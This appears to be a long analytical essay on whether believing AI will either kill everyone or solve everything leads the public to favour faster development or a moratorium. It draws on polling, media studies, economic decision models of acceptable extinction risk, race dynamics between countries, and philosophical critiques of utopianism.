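# Does the belief that AI will either kill everyone or solve everything lead the public to want faster development or a moratorium?

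## The question and how public opinion on AI forms

The all-or-nothing belief about artificial intelligence (AI) is that advanced AI will either destroy humanity or solve its great problems, with little likely in between. The public hears both claims from people who work on the technology. Several companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Enthusiasts expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. Some of the researchers building it, and some of their bosses, warn that it could kill everyone. Someone who takes both claims seriously could plausibly want governments and companies to speed up development or to halt it.

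One possibility is that this belief will make people want faster development. If superintelligence would cure cancer, each year of delay means more deaths from it. The danger can also seem like a reason to hurry. According to the race argument, someone who expects a rival country to build superintelligence regardless may want her own country to build it first.

The other prediction is that people will refuse the gamble. They may see no reason to risk their lives and families on a bet that someone else is placing. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* argued this in 2023, comparing the promised cures and clean energy with the risk of extinction and concluding that Americans generally don't want superintelligence. The article drew on a poll in which 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That result fits the prediction, but respondents could have given the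 same answer without weighing the possible benefits against the risk.

Some of the public may well want faster development while others want a moratorium. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI is related to their more general outlook on innovation. Some favor the precautionary principle of holding back a technology that might do great harm until someone understands the risks, while others favor unrestricted innovation. The same warning could push these two groups in different directions.

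Mixed feelings about AI are much more common than the all-or-nothing belief and easy to confuse with it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that many respondents endorse hopeful and fearful views at once. But a person can expect both better medical scans and fewer jobs while hardly thinking about extinction or utopia. Pollsters tend to ask about risks and benefits separately. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, had one set of questions on risks, including extinction, and another on benefits. These answers cannot identify people who expect one extreme or the other and nothing in between.

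### From acceleration to ban

The policies people might want run roughly from more AI sooner to none of a certain kind ever.

| Position | Meaning | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Policy or conduct meant to bring more powerful AI sooner | Subsidies, lighter rules |
| Ordinary regulation | Rules on how companies build and use AI, with no aim of changing the overall pace | Transparency or testing requirements |
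| Slowdown | Continued development at a deliberately lower pace | Longer gaps between more powerful systems |
| Moratorium (pause) | A temporary halt to developing more powerful AI, for a set time or until some condition holds | A six-month stop, or a halt until a regulator exists |
| Ban | A prohibition with no planned end, usually for superintelligence only | A law against building superintelligence |

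Someone who tells a pollster she favors restraint could mean any of the last four. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A person who gives that answer could want safety tests or want the laboratories shut.

Some poll questions combine two positions. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% were in favor, a figure that could include voters who cared only about the pause and others who cared only about the ban.

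Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose, as two polls from the same week of September 2026 show. In a Public First poll for Politico, people in six countries chose between pausing, because AI is already advanced enough, and continuing with more powerful systems for large benefits to humanity. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause. In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans could choose slower development, and very few wanted AI stopped completely. These results don't conflict, since a pause is not a permanent stop, but a headline writer could easily read them as contradictory evidence on whether the public wants to halt AI.

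Researchers also classify AI policies in different ways. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from soft regulation, such as slowing development without direct enforcement, to strong regulation, meaning bans. Its examples of strong regulation include the European Union's ban on real-time biometric surveillance, which forbids a use of AI but does not restrict building more powerful systems.

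The scale is a simplification because it ranks policies by strictness and ignores how much they cover. A superintelligence ban would permanently stop one kind of AI, while a moratorium would temporarily stop all advanced AI development. A person can consistently want superintelligence banned and medical AI as soon as possible. People can also support both AI development and regulation. In *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, University of Delaware researchers found in March 2020 that most Americans supported developing AI, a majority also wanted regulation, and few wanted a ban.

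### How people form a view of something unfamiliar

Most people have had no reason to decide what they think about superintelligence before a pollster asks, so many of their answers are weakly held. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks American attitudes. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed such regulation when researchers asked about opposing it instead. If opinions were firm, the two shares would add up to about 100% at most, but they add up to 108%. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists some likely causes: respondents agree with statements regardless of what they think, give the first acceptable answer, or are swayed by the order of the questions.

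The majority survives the reversal, since 37% were opposed and 63% were not, but its size becomes doubtful. The supplement to the survey, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), covered 1,099 US adults. For many items, it counted agreement only among people who had an opinion, which raises the percentages. Most respondents with an opinion supported bans on certain kinds of AI, but the researchers interpreted the results as a wish to slow development, not to halt it altogether.

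Framing is a second influence. By stressing some considerations over others, a message can change the weight people give them. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) presented AI's environmental effects as either good or bad. The favorable version lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI technologies, a small step toward favoring acceleration. People also bring their own frames. When Brewer and colleagues surveyed an American panel, respondents described AI as social progress and as a Pandora's box. Use of technology news predicted mentions of each, so the same reading habits may feed both hope and fear.

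Public opinion also varies in salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Someone can sincerely favor a moratorium and still never vote on it. Gallup's monthly telephone poll asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). When Pew Research Center gave registered voters a list of issues, 44% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Many people seem to care about AI when someone brings it up but seldom bring it up themselves.

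Finally, people without the time or knowledge to judge a question may adopt the view of a politician or expert they trust. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40% of Democrats. The parties might have differed anyway, but an older result makes it more plausible that people are taking cues. In one experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), among people who had not read about AI deception, 39% of Republicans wanted a complete stop to AI, compared with 28% of Democrats. The two questions differ a good deal, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but such a quick reversal looks more like people following their leaders than like long-settled conviction.

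Trust in institutions works in a similar way. In the 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, people who trusted the government were more inclined to favor regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to. More cues may be coming. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of Americans and Canadians whose findings indicate that politicians could easily turn existing disagreements about AI's economic effects into partisan ones.

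### Who supplies the extreme pictures

AI company leaders say both that AI could benefit everyone and that it could kill everyone. OpenAI's stated mission is to make highly capable AI benefit all of humanity, and Vox noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, readily grants that the same project carries a risk of wiping humanity out. By September 2026, employees were describing the risk more bluntly. Common Dreams reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and warned that many colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%.

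Safety campaigners repeat and sharpen such warnings, and technology optimists respond to them. In *AI Risks* (2023), Schneier and Sanders sorted the loudest voices into three groups: doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who worry about present harms such as biased policing; and warriors, who talk about national security and competition with China. They placed the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to address the world's problems by speeding up technology, among the warriors. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers, and the people they call doomsayers would not choose that label. Their essay still shows that many people in the debate reject the choice between doom and salvation and want to discuss other issues.

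UK news headlines in early 2023 presented AI as a danger more often than as a benefit. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) analysed 671 headlines about AI published between January and May 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. They classed 248 (37%) as "impending danger", 173 (26%) as explanation and 89 (13%) as positive capabilities, while another 77 were about failures or misuse. The monthly number of headlines rose about fivefold. Examples ranged from Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" to the promise of an AI doctor kinder than a human one. Roe and Perkins concluded that coverage swung between extremes and cast AI as "both hero and demon", with little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

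Their categories are broader than the all-or-nothing belief. "Impending danger" included a headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk, and "positive capabilities" included a well-written complaint to an airline. British readers in early 2023 saw many alarming headlines and fewer positive ones, and since the two messages generally appeared separately, readers would have had to combine them themselves. The study also did not measure what readers thought afterward. Roe and Perkins appeal to agenda-setting theory, which holds that heavy coverage makes an issue seem important, but Gallup's 1% three years later, though from another country, suggests that coverage has a limited effect.

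### Whose reaction, and what could reveal it

The general public hears about extinction risk (the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people) in passing, amid other news. Campaigners have accepted the argument and reorganized their lives around it. The people who build or govern AI also have investors, voters and rivals to think about. These groups need not react the same way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters and AI experts both favored regulation, but the voters rated large-scale risks to society as more likely and more serious. Worry also does not reliably stop people from building AI. Schneier and Sanders observed in 2023 that many of the doomsayers were developing it at full speed. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies at the frontier were calling for a slowdown,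 while Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

Different kinds of evidence are relevant to these groups. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, can show which policy follows from the belief, given a person's values and the odds she assigns, even if few people reason that way. The history of utopian promises helps explain why listeners might discount the claim that AI will solve everything but still believe that it could kill everyone.

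Polls record what people say they want but are poor at showing why. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which presents the AIMS results, acknowledges that such data provide little evidence about causes and does not generalize them beyond the United States, where most polling on this subject takes place. People also have many reasons besides fear of extinction to want AI stopped. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, reading about deceptive campaign uses of AI raised support for a complete stop from 29% to 38%.

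Such experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but they usually test a single message that people read once, without hearing counterarguments. Polls from before and after a prominent public warning are closer to real life, but they can't separate the warning's effect from that of other events in the same weeks. Campaigns show how the belief affects people who hold it strongly enough to act, and the conduct of developers and governments shows how much it influences decisions when money and rivalry are also involved. Earlier technologies that came with promises of both salvation and doom show how the public's first reaction held up over decades, but there are few of them, and the results may not carry over to AI.

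## What the belief implies for someone who reasons it through

Two people who believe AI will either kill everyone or solve everything can reasonably want different policies, such as getting superintelligence sooner or banning it. They may disagree about how likely the bad outcome is, how much better than ordinary life the good one would be, or whether waiting would improve the odds.

### A gamble with two outcomes

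Decision theorists usually compare gambles by expected value: they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a woman gives the value 1 to life as it is, meaning the future she expects if nobody builds superintelligence. Extinction has the value 0, and the good outcome has some value V above 1. If p is the chance of extinction, building superintelligence is worth (1 − p)V to her, which beats never building it when

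(1 − p)V > 1, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/V.

If she thinks the good outcome would be twice as good as ordinary life (V = 2), she should accept any risk below 50%. If she thinks it would be only a tenth better (V = 1.1), she should refuse any risk above about 9%. So at a 20% risk, two people who share the belief and agree on the odds can reach opposite conclusions.

V = 2 is a stronger claim than it may seem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. For anyone who refuses, a doubled lifespan has a V below 2, because V measures how much risk a person would take to get it.

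Many people expect neither extreme. The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* imagines a button with a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone, and criticizes the debate for ignoring the far more numerous futures in between. If those futures are ordinary life, p is the chance that everyone dies, and q is the chance of the good outcome, then pressing the button has a higher expected value than not pressing it when q(V − 1) > p. Here V is the value of the good outcome, on a scale where extinction is 0 and ordinary life is 1. When p and q are equal, V must be above 2, however small the chances are. Including the in-between futures lowers the stakes, but the answer still depends on V and on how p compares with q.

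### Waiting for better odds

Waiting may make superintelligence safer, but some people will die before it arrives. Suppose that going ahead today carries a 20% extinction risk and that waiting T years would cut the risk to 10%. If a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is m, she has roughly a 1 − mT chance of living through the wait. Waiting is then better as long as

(1 − mT)(0.9) > 0.8.

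If her annual risk of death, m, is 1%, roughly that of someone around sixty in a rich country, she should accept a wait of up to about 11 years. If m is 6%, roughly the risk for someone in her early eighties, she should accept less than two. V cancels because it multiplies both sides. In this calculation, the length of the wait therefore depends on her own life expectancy, and V matters only to whether superintelligence should be built at all.

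The same belief can therefore lead to several policies, from acceleration to a ban. If she thinks p will stay above 1 − 1/V no matter how long researchers work on safety, she should want a ban. If she thinks p will fall quickly enough to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, she should want a moratorium or a slowdown. If p already seems acceptable and is hardly falling, she should want acceleration.

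The model leaves out the value of the years she enjoys while waiting, which would favor a longer wait, and it holds m constant even though she is getting older. It treats V as known, though she may have good reasons to distrust promises of utopia. It also omits outcomes worse than death, medical progress without superintelligence, and any concern she has for her children or later generations. It assumes that if she decides not to build, nobody else will.

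### How large V could be

Economists have tried to derive something like V from how people value money and survival. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a year of life with consumption c the utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ = 1. Death has a utility of 0. The parameter γ is risk aversion: the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes life worth living, and Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, or $250,000 against $40,000 for an average American.

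When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū. At γ = 2, ū is 7 and an average American already has a utility of 6, so even infinite consumption would give a V of only 7/6 (about 1.17). By the simple formula, she should accept a risk of at most 14%. Jones's figure is half that, 7.1%, because he assumes that people would keep getting 2% richer each year without advanced AI.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. If risk aversion (γ) is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should shut the AI down immediately at every level of risk aversion he tests. Jones says he made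 up the 1% and 2% figures, but the model illustrates how a small difference in the estimated risk could turn an enthusiast into a supporter of a ban.

In his second model, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction but can also lengthen lives. In the optimistic version, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

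| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with γ of 2 or 3, going from rapid growth to infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, while doubling life expectancy raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units" because both concern survival, and that extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. If people reason at all like this, a promise to cure cancer should make them much more likely to support acceleration than a promise of riches.

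Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the extinction risk a person would accept. When Jones discounts the future less, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length but rises from 30% to 91% if they double. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction, but they would also gain from longer lives. The result depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, which few members of the public do.

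Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people instinctively consider the first worse, and that this view would lower the acceptable risk. His paper also doesn't model the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses, and corrected a coding error in 2025. In the corrected results, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

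### A planner who mostly refuses

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, favor restraint much more strongly. They ask what risk a benevolent planner, choosing for all humanity, would accept in exchange for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5, which they consider realistic. Under these assumptions, the planner should build such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With risk aversion of 1 the limit is 45%, and with 2 it is about 0.001%.

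If AI were certain to end humanity eventually, the baseline planner should accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control. If the danger rose without limit as people grew richer, the planner should never build AI. If halting development were impossible, even a planner with risk aversion of 1 should give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

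Both papers find that more risk-averse people should accept less danger, but their limits differ widely. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit is 4.9% even if AI doesn't lengthen lives, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Much of the gap comes from how they value ordinary life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, utility is zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people who consume that much already have 99.5% of the utility that unlimited wealth could give them, so V is barely above 1.

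The same assumptions imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Hardly anyone behaves that way, so the 0.28% figure is hard to take literally. Their baseline also includes no gain in individual lifespan, the one benefit that sharply raised Jones's limits. Their result better supports the narrower claim that someone who is already comfortable, and who expects AI mainly to increase wealth, has little reason to gamble.

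### Bostrom's case for speed, with a late pause

Bostrom expects the main benefit of superintelligence to be longer life. Responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since some 170,000 people already die every day. He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

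His simplest calculation uses life expectancy as the measure of value in the two-outcome gamble. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. V is then 1,400/40, or 35, and building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, V would be 1.5 and the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit depends mostly on assuming that superintelligence would defeat aging and on valuing a person's thousandth year of life as much as their coming year.

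He then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Take an extinction risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it by two percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and an 80% chance that the launch she missed would have gone well, so waiting costs her about two points as well. The best delay is therefore short, about eight months. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

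| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't improve at all, people die during the wait with no gain in safety. These answers also depend on how much people care about the far future. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year, the answer for a 50% risk that never falls changes from "launch now" to "never launch". When he also makes life after superintelligence twice as good, the answer returns to "launch now".

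In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so a pause just before release would improve safety more than one today. A supporter of this plan would oppose a moratorium if polled in 2026, but might support one later. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

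Summaries can easily omit that qualification. Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", although the next line did mention a pause near the end. In the discussion below the online version, Jan Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as support for acceleration.

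### The people the calculation leaves out

Critics mainly objected that Bostrom counts only people alive now, so his calculation includes the remaining years that eight billion people would lose to extinction but leaves out all later generations. One critic argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

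Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this as the correct moral view overall, only as one component worth examining separately. In 2003 he had started from the opposite assumption, that future people count, and showed that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. But counting future people doesn't always rule out the gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

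Kulveit's objection is different and probably matters more for public opinion. People who are alive now have wishes that a count of healthy years ignores. They want their children to be happy, and they want the world not to end. The two-outcome gamble can include such a wish. Suppose someone gives an extra value K to humanity's survival, on top of her own life. She should then go ahead only if

p < (V − 1)/(V + K).

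With V = 2, the acceptable risk is 50% if K is 0, 33% if K is 1 and 10% if K is 8. With Bostrom's V of 35, K would have to be about 300 for the acceptable risk to fall to 10%. So concern for humanity can easily lead someone with modest hopes to turn the offer down, but someone who truly expects to live for 1,400 years would need to care enormously about posterity to do the same.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that people care that much about humanity's survival, citing falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change, and a study by Schubert and colleagues whose participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly. Bostrom's critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out, and that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Birth rates and the climate response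 involve small sacrifices for distant descendants, while the critic was describing a future with no descendants at all. Neither participant offered direct evidence of how much personal risk people would refuse for humanity's sake.

Other commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* described outcomes worse than extinction, such as a few people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. An outcome with a value below 0 lowers the acceptable risk, and someone who considers such an outcome likely should refuse even a very large V. Several asked why society shouldn't pursue longer life in other ways, such as longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait for superintelligence.

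One commenter doubted that most people want biological immortality, which many religious people, and many educated people who aren't religious, find repellent. For them V could be below 1, in which case no extinction risk would be low enough to accept. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objected on moral grounds and called acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even at 58 he was not impatient for superintelligence, because he feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

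### When a rival will build anyway

In all these calculations, a person who refuses the gamble keeps life as it is. If the race argument is right, she doesn't have that option. Her country's restraint may not lower p, and it could raise p if a more careless rival builds AI instead. She is then choosing between two gambles, and she may prefer the one her own country controls.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% whoever builds superintelligence. Each country values a good outcome at 1.1 if it finishes first and at 0.9 if the rival does, perhaps because its citizens would have to live under the rival's rules. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for one country are:

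| Own country's choice | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Build | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If the rival builds, a country does better by building too (0.80) than by halting (0.72). Both countries would be better off if neither built. The race argument is therefore a reason for one country not to halt alone, but the same numbers support a joint halt. In this example, neither country would gain by cheating, because building while the other halts is worth only 0.88, less than a joint halt. Each would only need to trust that the other had stopped.

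A bigger prize makes agreement harder. If finishing first is worth 1.5, both countries still prefer a joint halt, worth 1, to a race, worth 0.96. But a country that secretly builds while its rival halts can expect 1.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off if both cheat, so a treaty would need inspections and penalties. A firm belief in utopia can undermine a moratorium even among people who would rather have one than a race.

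Growiec and Prettner describe the race similarly and add that an agreement within the United States would fail if China did not cooperate. They also note that racing leaves less time to make AI safe, so a country that joins the race may raise p. A few company heads and political leaders may make the decision, and they could be more willing to gamble than the average citizen or feel that competition forces them to.

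Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could push work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs. Better chips and methods could also accumulate in the meantime, making progress explosive once the pause ended. A worldwide prohibition might avoid some of this, but he fears that it would become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He still considers a limited deal possible. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems came within reach, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centers were idle. His objections therefore apply much more to an early or one-sided halt than to a short joint one.

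### Who should want speed

If people reason roughly this way, their circumstances should predict their views. Among those who hold the all-or-nothing belief, the old and the seriously ill should be the most eager for faster development, because they are the least likely to survive a delay. Poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. In Jones's model, extra consumption is worth more to the poor, and Bostrom argues that anyone whose present life is hard has less to lose. People who are young, healthy and comfortable should prefer to wait.

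Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not reflect these interests. An old man may care more about his grandchildren than about his own chance of rejuvenation, and a young woman may badly want a cure for her parents. Age groups may also differ in how dangerous they think AI is. Comparing age groups in a poll would therefore be a weak test. A better test would compare older and younger people who give similar answers about AI's danger and benefits.

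Support for faster development should also depend on how much good people expect AI to do if it goes well. People who are sure that AI will cure aging or cancer should lean toward faster development, and those who expect only more wealth should lean toward restraint, especially if they are already well off. Parents and others who care strongly about humanity's survival should accept less risk than people who think mainly of themselves.

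People's views of safety research should affect which policy they support. If they expect research to reduce the danger over time, a moratorium makes sense. If they think the danger will never fall, waiting gains them nothing, and they should favor either a permanent ban or going ahead now. A poll could test this by asking whether people think AI can be made safe and how long that would take.

People who accept the race argument should oppose a halt by their own country alone but support one that also binds its rivals, provided that inspectors can verify it. Anyone who opposes even a verified joint halt must have another reason, such as a low estimate of the danger or a very high V.

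## Why promises of utopia are distrusted

Someone deciding whether superintelligence is worth the danger needs a rough estimate of V, the value of the good outcome compared with ordinary life. Most people hear about that outcome from companies that sell AI, and they may have older reasons to distrust anyone who promises a perfect future. If they discount the promise but still believe that AI could kill everyone, the gamble looks much worse to them.

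### Popper and Berlin on perfect societies

In his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper criticized the idea of first deciding what the ideal society would be and then working out the steps that lead to it. He called this utopianism and thought it led to violence, though many people find it sensible. He argued that people can use science to work out how to reach a goal but not to choose their final goal, so those with different ideals can't always settle the matter by argument. The plan works only if everyone keeps to one goal for a long time, so its supporters have to win over their rivals or crush them. As people's wishes change along the way, the planners also have to suppress criticism.

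Popper advised people to get rid of concrete evils and leave happiness to private effort. This allowed for ambitious reform, and he recommended hospitals, medical schools and a minimum income. People can agree fairly easily that disease and poverty are bad, even when they disagree about the ideal life. He also denied that the happiness of later generations could justify one generation's misery.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made a different objection in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He argued that the things people value most can conflict. For example, complete liberty for the powerful leaves the weak without a decent life, and strict justice rules out mercy. He thought a world where all good things exist together was incoherent as well as unattainable. He added that even partial solutions create new problems that nobody can foresee.

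Berlin also explained that belief in such a world is dangerous because, to someone who thinks a final solution to humanity's problems is possible, no sacrifice seems too great. The gamble formula gives the same result, since the acceptable extinction risk, 1 − 1/V, approaches 100% as V grows without limit. Berlin answered that the sacrifices are certain but the ideal they are meant to achieve never arrives.

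AI enthusiasts reasonably reply that patients can want a cure for cancer without agreeing on an ideal life or a blueprint for society. Popper wanted governments to fight disease, and Berlin accepted that people can relieve hunger and injustice. Neither philosopher gives a reason to reject an AI system that finds new drugs.

The reply works less well for superintelligence. Popper wanted reformers to attack evils directly and warned against pursuing a distant ideal to remove them. Building a system that surpasses humans at nearly everything, then expecting it to cure cancer, is very indirect. Someone would have to decide who controls the system, what it should aim at, and how people should live once it does their work. Popper thought science could not answer such questions about ends.

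His complaint about sacrificing one generation for another applies only partly. In Bostrom's calculation, the people who bear the risk would also be the ones to live longer, though many of them never agreed to this.

### Catastrophe, then paradise

Forecasts about AI also resemble an old religious story in which the world ends and a better one replaces it. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI.

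*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with religious apocalyptic texts. Moravec and Kurzweil see the present world as flawed because human bodies learn slowly and then die. They describe a new world in cyberspace, which people enter by copying their minds into machines that can even recreate the dead. As in the religious texts, they present the change as near and inevitable, but technological evolution brings it about instead of God.

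Geraci contrasted this with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions make it easier to regard a robot as having a spirit. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The robots could be sacred without anyone having to leave this world for a better one. The contrast suggests that the apocalyptic forecasts come partly from Western religion as well as from the technology.

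Geraci, however, was explaining why such forecasts attract people, not why people distrust them. He thought the familiar religious themes gave the books authority, and he cited a *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil and a film about him that sold out at a festival. These are better evidence of curiosity than of belief, since the *Rolling Stone* writer did not share Kurzweil's views. The same themes could easily put off both readers who dislike religion and readers who already follow one.

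In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot extended the religious comparison to warnings about AI. In the religious sequence, a prophet warns a corrupt world, a time of suffering follows, humanity is nearly destroyed, a savior intervenes, and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering, a hostile superintelligence is the threat, and the researcher who makes AI safe is the savior. Thelot concluded that the warnings are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

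That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance, because whether an AI system is dangerous depends on how it behaves. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of apocalypse, but any prediction of human extinction must have failed so far for people to be alive to list it.

In the religious story, paradise follows catastrophe, and God has settled the outcome in advance. People with the all-or-nothing belief about AI expect either paradise or catastrophe, and they may think that human decisions will determine which. If so, they have a reason to campaign for a moratorium or for acceleration that believers in a fixed outcome lack.

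Thelot also asks who gets to be saved, which is probably closer to what ordinary listeners wonder. Thelot suspects that only people with access to the right technology would enter the promised paradise, while everyone else waited for the benefits to gradually reach them.

### A company head tries to sound hopeful

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, anticipated several of these reactions in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI. He gave four reasons why he and his company had said so little about those benefits before. Market forces would probably deliver many of them anyway, whereas people could still change the risks. A company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist. Some AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, which he called dangerous. And science-fiction images such as uploaded minds make the claims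 seem unreal to most people.

He still defended describing a much better world. He argued that people need something to hope for, as well as fear, to put aside their quarrels and deal with the danger. Berlin might have partly agreed, because he thought utopias did more than anything else to widen people's sense of what humans could achieve, and he objected to them only as guides to conduct.

To make his hopes believable, Amodei was specific about both benefits and limits. He wrote about five areas, beginning with physical health, and asked what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He thought the discoveries that drive progress in biology, such as gene editing, could come at least ten times as fast. But he rejected the idea of an overnight transformation, because cells take time to grow, some data doesn't exist, and clinical trials take years. He also said that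 everything in the essay could easily be wrong.

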